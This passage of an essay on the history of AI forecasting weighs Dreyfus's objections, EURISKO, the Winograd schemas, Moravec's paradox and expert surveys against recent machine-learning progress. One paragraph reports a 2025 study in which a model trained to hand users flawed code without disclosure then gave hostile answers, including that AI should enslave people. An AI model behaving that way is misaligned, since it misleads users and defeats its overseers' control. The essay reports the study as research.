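The transhumanists tended to treat a promising program as a beginning and a disappointing one as a delay. EURISKO, which Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, impressed Drexler more than any other program. Some of its heuristics were rules for changing other heuristics or inventing new ones. Its best-known success was in *Traveller*, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a fixed budget and have them fight. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles while Lenat reviewed the results and steered the search. Their fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and they won again the next year after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

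Drexler saw EURISKO as early evidence that machines could take over design work. If a program could improve the rules by which it improved itself, it might become much more capable with more computing power and time.

Lenat had reached a less hopeful conclusion before Drexler's book came out. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown published a paper on why EURISKO and its predecessor AM appeared to work. AM explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Lisp is so close to that kind of mathematics that these changes often produced another meaningful idea, such as a new type of number. Much of AM's apparent creativity therefore came from the language Lenat had chosen. Small changes to heuristics were much less likely to produce anything useful, so Lenat had to devise a new way of writing heuristics for EURISKO.

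He came to think that both programs had run out of interesting discoveries because they started with too little knowledge. A program could learn only things close to the knowledge it already had. He decided that people would first have to give machines an enormous stock of common sense, so he started Cyc.

EURISKO was thus a better example of the first-step fallacy than of real progress. Drexler's mistake was the reverse of the AI effect. Sceptics attributed a success to an easy task when it might have come from the machine, while he credited the machine with a success that owed a good deal to Lenat and to the choice of game. Either judgement could be tested by seeing whether the method worked elsewhere, and EURISKO's method never became the general designer Drexler had hoped for.

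Moravec's claim that computers were too weak could also have been an excuse, but it implied that programs would improve on faster machines, and in the 1990s some did. Good's revisions were harder to defend because when he moved his date from 1978 to 1994, he gave no comparable way to check his reasoning before the new date.

### What would have changed their minds?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about AI's future are less about the technology than about how technology changes over time. They place a heavy burden of argument on those who think AI will inevitably transform society. The claim of inevitability does need strong support, but Aaronson's experience is a reason to require the same from people who claim there is almost no chance of AI for fifty years.

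Yudkowsky tried to find out what such confidence was based on. At a conference where several prominent researchers had agreed that human-level AI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, as in the story of Jack's kite. At the time, the best programs scored 50 to 60%. A few months later one reached about 70%, and in 2019, around the time the two years ran out, programs reached about 90%.

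The question was a good one, because someone who knows what machines will be unable to do in ten years should also know some things they will be unable to do in two. It is equally fair to ask people who expect AI soon what machines will achieve in the next two years. Yudkowsky offered no answer of his own. He wrote that no sign short of a working human-level AI would prove that one was near, and that hardly anyone could predict its arrival more than a year or two ahead. Very little could contradict that position before such an AI arrived.

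He described the sceptics' usual conditions for changing their minds in much the same terms. They would believe that AI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine's intelligence impressed them in conversation. He thought that none of these would happen until AI was already there. Mark Srednicki was more specific. Replying to Aaronson in 2023, he saw no sign that even human-level AI was close, and he proposed a test that anyone could check, which was whether a program could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how common prime numbers are, from only the basic facts the proof needs.

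The twentieth-century forecasters also differed in how easily their forecasts could be proved wrong. The range McCarthy gave in 1984 would be wrong only if AI arrived before 1989 or had not arrived by 2484. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was easier to prove wrong. Drexler gave no date for programmed AI, so he could not be wrong about when it would arrive.

Dreyfus's central claim could have been refuted at any time by a hand-written program that understood ordinary stories as well as a four-year-old does. A machine that learned to do this from examples would not have refuted it, because the claim was about rules that people write down. But such a machine would have removed the main reason his argument gave for expecting AI to be late.

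## Did the objections hold against machines that learn?

In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, distinguished two ways of building an intelligent machine. Researchers in symbolic AI tried to describe exactly how a machine should behave and then design one that did. Rosenblatt thought it "both easier and more profitable" to describe the machine itself exactly and then find out how it behaves. He expected intelligent behaviour to be hard to formalise, so he formalised the process of learning it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote in 1988 that he had turned out to be right about how hard intelligent behaviour is to formalise.

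Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, follow Rosenblatt's plan. Their designers specify the structure of the network, a task, and a rule for changing the connection strengths. The basic task is to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error is

−ln p.

Suppose a story says that Jack will make Janet take a kite "back", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, for an error of 1.61. The rule calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then adjusts every connection to reduce it. If the probability rises to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. Meta used this method to train Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

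The training procedure is fully formal, because a computer can carry out every step without judgement. Yet no programmer tells the model that children seldom want two kites. Training tends to store that knowledge because it makes some sentences easier to predict. The knowledge is spread over billions of connection strengths, in a form that people can only partly read. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

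### What the Dreyfus brothers said about neural networks

The Dreyfus brothers accepted in 1988 that their argument against rules did not apply to neural networks, because a network needs no theory of its subject. But they thought the approach might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail" for other reasons.

They worried mainly about generalisation. A trained network has to respond in the same way to new cases of the same type, but any set of examples fits many types. Intelligence tests, for instance, ask how a sequence continues. Every continuation follows some rule, but most people agree on which one is reasonable. Designers can restrict a network to the generalisations they want. The brothers objected that the intelligence then belongs to the designers, and that the network will lack the common sense to adapt to a context they did not plan for.

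They suggested that a network might share people's sense of what is reasonable if it had the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human desires and emotions, and a body that moves and gets hurt as ours do. People also pick up goals from their culture. If all this was necessary, neural networks had "a very long way to go".

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) illustrated the problem with a story about an army project. Researchers trained a network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest, and it succeeded even on photographs held back from training. Then it failed on a new set. Someone noticed that the first photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story is probably a legend, since the essayist Gwern traced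 many versions and found no original experiment.

By 1992 Dreyfus had also taken an interest in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of backgammon games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. He thought this kind of learning resembled how people acquire skills. But in a game the rules determine the reward, while in ordinary life a programmer would need a rule for how satisfying each action is, and people have no such rule. He judged substantial progress towards this kind of AI "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

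These objections imply four claims that evidence can test:

- **Common sense.** Networks trained on examples will not understand everyday situations as people do.
- **Context.** They will not pick out which facts are relevant in a new situation.
- **Generalisation.** They will fail, or learn the wrong lesson, outside the settings that their designers planned for.
- **Embodiment.** They cannot overcome these failings without something like a human body and human needs.

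The brothers hedged some of this with "perhaps", so a failed test counts against the claim more than against them.

### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on an example in Winograd's thesis. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. In another example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). An examiner chooses one version of each sentence at random, so a program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun will be right half the time, whereas people score about 95%.

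*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only competition, held in 2016, tested six programs on 60 similar pronoun problems from books and magazines. Most relied on stored knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Researchers made progress once they used networks that had already learned from large amounts of text. The figure for 2018 comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

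| Date | Best score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 from the competition |
| 2018 | 57.1% | 285 Winograd sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of the same sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | The same 273 |

In 2011 Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of problem and learn nothing about understanding. Kocijan, Davis and three other researchers concluded that he was right. Some of the sentences were too easy. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired. A program can correctly choose the roof just because texts often mention repairing roofs. Another team found 37 such sentences among the 273.

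The easy sentences cannot explain the result, however. A score of 90.1% means 246 correct answers. Even if the program got all 37 easy ones right, it still answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%. A more serious problem is that the sentences had been online for years, so the training text may have contained discussions of them. When researchers corrected for flaws of this kind, scores dropped significantly.

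In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues still considered common sense unsolved, partly because models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. The best models no longer fail in this way. A chatbot in 2026 can say which kite Janet would return and why, and it can do the same for a story made up on the spot.

Conversation is a broader test. *Transforming Agency* (2024) explains that supporters of embodied theories of mind once used it to mark the limit of computers, which could play chess but not pass the Turing test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes of chat leaves much of common sense untested, but Dreyfus had doubted that programs would get this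 far without sharing a human life.

### How a model finds what is relevant

Dreyfus's best example of relevance, from 1992, is a baseball manager whose computer holds every player's statistics. The manager replaces one batter with another who has a lower overall average but a higher one in day games. The team's owner objects that the substitute also does badly against left-handed pitchers. They could keep citing statistics, but more facts would not settle which facts matter. Dreyfus called this the circularity of relevance, because people use the situation they are in to recognise which facts are relevant, and they use the relevant facts to recognise the situation.

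He considered letting a program collect statistics on which features matter, but a feature may matter only in combination with others. Three hundred features, each present or absent, have 2^300 possible combinations (about 2 × 10^90), so no program could keep a separate record for each combination.

Language models do not keep separate records. Most use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query, and for that token and each earlier one a list called a key. It multiplies the query and a key number by number and adds up the products to get a score s. In simplified form, the weight that it gives to token j is

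w_j = e^(s_j) / (the sum of e^s over all those tokens).

Suppose the sentence about the trophy ends with "large", and "trophy" scores 3 while "suitcase" scores 1. If we ignore the other words, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so "trophy" affects the model's representation of "large" much more than "suitcase" does. The word "small" has a different query, which could reverse the weights. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries and keys, so nobody has to write a rule for which words are relevant. The model repeats the calculation through many layers, which lets it combine several ambiguous clues, much as Papert's two equations together determine x and y.

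Dreyfus had not ruled out statistics in principle. He thought the brain gathered them "on a scale far beyond current or foreseeable computers". This part of his case depended on the size of computers, and training on trillions of tokens is on the sort of scale he thought impractical.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian critique of machine learning, accepts that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem that Dreyfus identified. Its remaining objection is that a model calculates relevance without caring about anything. That may be true, but a machine that picks out the right facts without caring can still do the work. Like Searle's Chinese room, the objection has no bearing on when human-level AI will arrive.

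A related critique with more practical consequences concerns hallucination, the error a language model makes when it invents a fact and states it confidently. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to the structure of systems that imitate the connections in language but have no world of their own. The same month, researchers at OpenAI argued that training teaches models to guess, as students do in exams, because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. If they are right, developers can reduce the errors by rewarding models for admitting uncertainty. Hallucinations persist in 2026, but they have not stopped models from doing long and demanding work.

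### Proofs, programs and wrong lessons

In 2025 language models reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A model might do well on a published test because its training data contained the answers, but these proofs couldn't have been in the training data because nobody had found them yet. The systems had generalised well beyond the examples people had supplied.

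Reports of what models cannot do go out of date quickly. Martin and Williams (2025) had regularly asked chatbots for formal proofs since late 2022, and wrote in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* that deductive logic did not seem to be the chatbots' "strongest suit".

Programming tests whether a machine can notice its own failures and correct them. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that a network could not recognise when its training was inappropriate, so a person had to notice the failure and retrain it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimated in 2025 that the language models of 2019 could handle only software tasks that take a person a few seconds. In 2026 AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They run their programs, notice when a test has failed and try something else, which matters because no one can plan in advance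 for every situation that comes up in a day's work.

Models still differ from the human experts in the Dreyfus brothers' account, who improve with every success and mistake. A model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can keep notes on a job but does not become more skilled by doing it.

Networks also still learn things that nobody intended. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes "shortcut learning", in which a network finds a statistical pattern that gives correct answers in training for the wrong reasons, as in the story of the tanks. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant gave the user code with security flaws and did not point them out. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, including statements that AI should enslave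 people. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time. It had apparently learned a broader kind of bad behaviour than the examples contained.

The brothers predicted something close to this, since the examples fitted more than one type and the network settled on one that its trainers had not expected. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to control these systems. But the brothers also wrongly inferred that networks would be of little use outside toy problems.

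### Moravec's paradox

If understanding requires a body, machines should do worst at whatever depends most on having one. Moravec made a similar observation in *Mind Children*, writing that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This reversal of what people find easy and hard is now known as Moravec's paradox.

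He explained it by evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to perfect perception and movement, but abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and walking feel easy only because people are so good at them.

There is a good modern example in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a post by a robotics company. A language model can solve an Olympiad problem but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed what autonomous robots could do in February 2026:

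| Task | Stage reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place warehouse items | In commercial use | Over 99% reliable |
| Deliver food | Pilot schemes | Small zones in a few cities |
| Fold basic laundry | Works in the laboratory | One company reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans |
| Clean a kitchen | Serious limits, even in the laboratory | No robot could do the dishes, put things away and wipe the surfaces |
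| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | The best robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |

The main obstacle was again generalisation, in this case to new objects and places. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing one task in the setting where engineers had trained it. In one exception, Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to them. But on the company's "Olympic" tasks, which included turning a key in a lock, their average success rate was only about 52%.

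In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their best-known robots could handle any stairs or doorway (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*). "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved. By August, people in San Francisco could hire a humanoid robot to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, experts said wider use would take years.

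Moravec's paradox still describes the gap between mathematics and housework, but it works less well as a general rule. Autonomous vehicles and delivery robots navigate cities, although Moravec gave mobility as an example of what was hard for machines. Machines also recognise objects well, after a breakthrough around 2012. People have often decided which tasks are easy for machines only after machines could do them. Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines and translation among the easier ones, yet in 1965 Dreyfus had considered translation AI's clearest failure because it needed so much everyday understanding.

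*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the site AI as Normal Technology, points out that nobody has tested the rule on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers pay little attention to either kind. If they look only at tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the rule will appear to hold even if it doesn't hold for tasks in general.

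The essay also suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a machine can get quick and accurate feedback. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn who won each one, but it cannot get a reliable verdict on millions of legal arguments. This fits the later progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or test a program, and the difficulty of robotics, where mistakes take time and money.

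Robots lack training data as well. People have written trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded what a hand does and feels while washing a pan. For most of its Olympic tasks, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data. If data is the bottleneck, robots should improve as they gather experience, without anyone having to reproduce a billion years of evolution. Some evidence supports this. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the Toyota Research Institute compared a robot model first trained on many tasks with models trained on single tasks. The general model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks.

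The evidence on embodiment is therefore mixed. Machines still lag badly at physical skills, but they learned language and mathematics without a body. In 2023, Durt, Froese and Fuchs, who come from the embodied tradition themselves, explained this by arguing that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, so a model can learn it from text. A machine can learn those patterns without a body even if people needed bodies to create them.

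### The sceptics' best case today

Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, made the most careful sceptical case of the deep-learning era. Her 2021 paper describes four fallacies that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon. People treat narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence. They judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for people. They describe programs in human terms, which Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain, although psychologists have found that thought depends heavily on the body and emotions.

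Her point about words applies especially to tests. A program that does best on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned only the patterns in that test. The Winograd schemas support her, because they turned out to be a poor test of common sense in general. But people want the proof of an open conjecture, or a program that works, for its own sake rather than as a measure of something else. The objection about narrow successes has also weakened, since the same models now write, program and do mathematics.

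Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in 2025, when chatbots were already in wide use. They still held that human-level AI is impossible, partly because speakers keep creating new situations that no sample of past conversations can represent. If this prevented machines from coping with new situations, their performance should break down as tasks became longer and more varied. Instead, the tasks they can handle have become much longer since 2019. The argument could still be right about some limit that machines have not reached, but no one has been able to use it to locate that limit.

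Other sceptics accept that models perform well but deny that they understand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several versions of this view. The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, rather than grounded concepts. Mariel Goddu and colleagues say that models don't know anything in the human sense. The review leaves open the possibility that some AI systems have a form of understanding. This debate matters for how people should treat and trust these systems, but a lack of understanding implies a late date only if instrumental knowledge is too weak for some kinds of work, as once seemed plausible for mathematics.

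In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The respondents know the technology, and most had no obvious reason to play it down. But they answered before most of the progress in mathematics and programming described above. The question was also only about current approaches, so someone could give the same answer and still expect human-level AI soon if they thought researchers would find the missing ideas.

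Hofstadter's view moved in the opposite direction. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was "clueless about being clueless". When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it had answered October 2016. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that he now expected AI to eclipse people soon. He was particularly surprised that a network in which signals pass in only one direction could do so much, because he had spent his career arguing that thought depends on loops.

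Hofstadter's alarm does not show what machines can do, but he was not an AI enthusiast. He had explained away Deep Blue's success, warned that the Winograd test would reward tricks, and found errors in GPT-3 himself. He changed his mind when networks did things that his own theory of thought implied they could not do, which is a better reason than being impressed by a conversation.

### Was Dreyfus right?

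Dreyfus died in 2017, before any of these systems appeared, and people now cite their success both for and against him.

On one reading, the success of machines that learn vindicates him. He said nobody could write down everyday understanding as rules, and nobody did. Machines acquired it only when researchers stopped trying to state it and let networks learn from examples. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) extends the point to physical skill, using Cook Ding, a butcher in a Daoist story who carves oxen by feel. An expert system with a rule for every angle of the wrist would fail, and robots improved when researchers let them learn by imitation and by trial and error.

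Dreyfus also thought that a network's success would show that a skill needs no theory. His evidence was NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to read text aloud from strings of seven characters. When researchers trained it from different starting points, they found no consistent features inside it. But in 2024 researchers at Anthropic identified millions of features in one of the company's models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to both text and pictures. Larger networks like this seem to contain something like concepts, though far too many for anyone to have listed by hand.

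On the other reading, the same success refutes him. He wrote in 1965 that significant progress on everyday tasks would need computers of an entirely different sort. In 1992 he thought that building a learning device "sufficiently like us" was at least as unlikely as capturing common sense in symbols. The devices that succeeded were ordinary digital machines, and they were not much like us, since they had no needs and no childhood. He also thought no programmer could define the rewards, but developers managed this by training a second network to predict which answers people would prefer.

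Martin and Williams explain how both readings can be partly right. They start from a little-known feature of Deep Blue, its database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had occurred in those games, Deep Blue checked which moves had been chosen, how strong the players were and how the games had ended, and it favoured the moves that had done well. Dreyfus had considered programs that search every line of play, use a mathematical shortcut or follow experts' rules of thumb, but not programs that use a record of what experts actually did. Such a record let Deep Blue benefit from the grandmasters' skill without having that skill itself or needing them to explain it.

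A language model does this with a much larger record. Dreyfus may therefore have been right that people acquire understanding through their bodies and cultures, and that they cannot put it into rules. But people had already left a great deal of evidence of that understanding in writing, and a machine could learn from it without first living a human life. This weakens his reasons for expecting machines to take so long more than it weakens his account of human skill.

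## How accurate have predictions about AI been, on both sides?

Critics of AI like to quote mistaken predictions by Simon and Minsky, and enthusiasts like to quote one by Dreyfus about chess. These few famous mistakes can't show how well either side predicted, so several researchers have reexamined old polls and collected all the forecasts they could find that gave a date. There have also been large surveys of AI researchers since 2016, and the dates of some forecasts in them have now passed.

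### The poll of 1972

The oldest known poll of experts about human-level AI dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field had estimated how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years, and 42% for more than 50. Nobody had built such a machine by 2022, so the most common answer, more than 50 years, was right and the other two were wrong.

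Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that the median answer in the 1972 poll of computer scientists was 50 years, longer than in almost all surveys of experts in the following decades. She counted 63 answers in the poll, but only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the main collection of published forecasts. Computer scientists in 1972 were therefore less optimistic, as a group, than quotations from the time suggest.

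According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie wrote little about the poll's method, and it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected AI in 35 years might have picked 50 years. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. They had also seen sixteen years of slow progress since the Dartmouth workshop, so their answers are poor evidence about what people in the field expected in 1957.

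### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year so that he could compare them. He used the year by which a forecaster gave AI an even chance of arriving, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. When someone predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligent AI, he used the date without correcting it. This method misrepresents cautious forecasts. For example, it would turn McCarthy's 1977 guess of five to 500 years into a prediction for 2229.

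About a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which weakly supports the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They compared 62 "expert" forecasts with 33 "non-expert" ones and found that the predicted waits for AI were almost identical. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasts suffered from the same biases. The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because those forecasts were bound to be short-range. A forecast made in 1965, for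 example, could fail by 2012 only if it gave AI less than 47 years.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record whether a forecaster was an expert. It recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", meaning that the person had relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. The comparison treated only these entries as expert predictions, so AI researchers who argued for their dates counted as non-experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others were counted in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

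Armstrong then supplied a new breakdown:

| Who made the forecast | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So experts and laypeople did differ, and the people with no connection to the subject expected AI to take the longest. This removes the evidence that experts were no more accurate than laypeople, but it doesn't show that they were more accurate.

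Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted the forecasts for reasons that don't depend on the spreadsheet. Expert forecasts often differed by fifty years, so most of them had to be badly wrong. People develop good judgement mainly on tasks they repeat and get quick feedback on, and nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting human-level AI. Finally, managers can often estimate how long hard work will take, but no one can predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians seldom even try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

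Muehlhauser looked at who made the forecasts in an edited version of the collection, which had 65 entries. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 others, but Muehlhauser lists 29, which would make the total 75. Many of the forecasters belonged to the same circles as the people who built the collection, so a search that started elsewhere might have produced different dates.

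Hardly any AI researchers in the 1980s had named a date for human-level AI, and the collection includes only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992. That is too few to show whether researchers of that decade expected human-level AI too soon.

### Dreyfus on chess

Sceptics seldom gave dates either, but some of their claims were specific enough to check, the best known being about chess. According to the Chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, Dreyfus asserted in 1965 that no computer program could beat even a ten-year-old. Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* credited him with saying that no computer would ever play even amateur chess.

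In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and reported that a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. In 1967 Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus in 37 moves, according to the game records in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* puts its strength that year at the level of a good high-school player. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur" and protested that he had only described the state of the art. That is true of the sentence quoted here, though the description was out of date within two years.

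Dreyfus also made predictions, and he was wrong about chess, although he never made the mistake people remember him for. In the 1965 paper he classed chess among the activities that digital computers could manage "to only a small extent", and called one common way of programming it "doomed to failure". By 1972 he thought that Mac Hack had "reached a point of saturation", as he expected given the limitations of digital computers. But programs kept improving. One played at master level in the 1980s, and another beat the world champion in 1997.

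Some of Dreyfus's opponents were further off than he was. Dreyfus quotes Michie, who wrote in 1968 that machines could already play chess "at championship level", when the best program played like a middling amateur. Simon's forecast of a computer champion was thirty years early. Dreyfus also made one good prediction about chess, that a player who could call on a machine to work out variations would be a "formidable opponent". In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could use computers too.

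### "The boundary is near"

Dreyfus's broader warning is harder to assess. In 1965 he concluded that AI's difficulties suggested "that the boundary is near", and in 1972 he repeated this almost word for word. He didn't say how near it was or how anyone would recognise it.

Dreyfus said which tasks he thought were beyond digital computers. He thought they could play checkers, prove theorems in simple branches of logic and read a typed page, and he expected limited success with chess and Go. He considered riddles, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns "totally intractable". Machines later mastered these tasks in roughly that order. A program won the world checkers title in 1994, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat a top Go player in 2016. Good machine translation arrived at about the same time as AlphaGo. The main exception is image recognition,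 which improved dramatically before computer Go did. Dreyfus was mostly right about which tasks were harder, but wrong that digital computers would never do the hardest ones.

Armstrong and Sotala, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later assessed Dreyfus's 1965 paper and were impressed. Although Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the experts, he correctly predicted that their optimism would fade, and he was often right for the right reasons, as when he explained why computers would struggle with ambiguous language. They thought his main fault was pushing his conclusions to extremes, and that he had failed to foresee new methods. They quote him as saying only that the boundary "may be near", which makes his warning sound more cautious than it was.

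A sceptic can build a good record by never changing the forecast. Someone who said every year from 1956 to 2015 that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years would have been right sixty times in a row, without knowing anything about computers. Dreyfus deserves more credit than such a forecaster, because he ranked the tasks and gave reasons that others could check. But the decades without human-level AI after 1965 don't by themselves show that he had found a limit on what computers can do.

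### Hofstadter's guess

Douglas Hofstadter made a clearer prediction about chess in 1979. He wrote that programs might be able to beat anyone, but that they would not be "exclusively" chess programs. They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, so one might refuse a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. He presented this as speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

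Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. He judged that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction about computer chess, since Deep Blue played at nearly the highest level without being able to answer simple questions about chess, such as what checkmate is. But he thought Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak.

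A year later Deep Blue won the rematch. Davis had allowed for this and held that a reasoner who can think abstractly would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. That may be true, but Hofstadter had predicted something different, that a machine would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, and that prediction was false.

### What AI researchers have expected since 2016

AI Impacts carried out much larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It wrote to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

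| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the expert dates for when machines could do every task better than people and when they could do every job were 69 years apart. The answers should be similar, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. The wording of the question made more difference than seven years of progress, so anyone who quotes "the expert date" from these surveys has to say which question it answers. Only about 15% of the people contacted in 2023 replied, although it was still the largest survey of its kind.

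The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a change this large suggests that the earlier date had little basis.

The 2016 survey also asked about particular tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened:

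| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | Programs did this by 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots did this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots still could not do this reliably in early 2026 |

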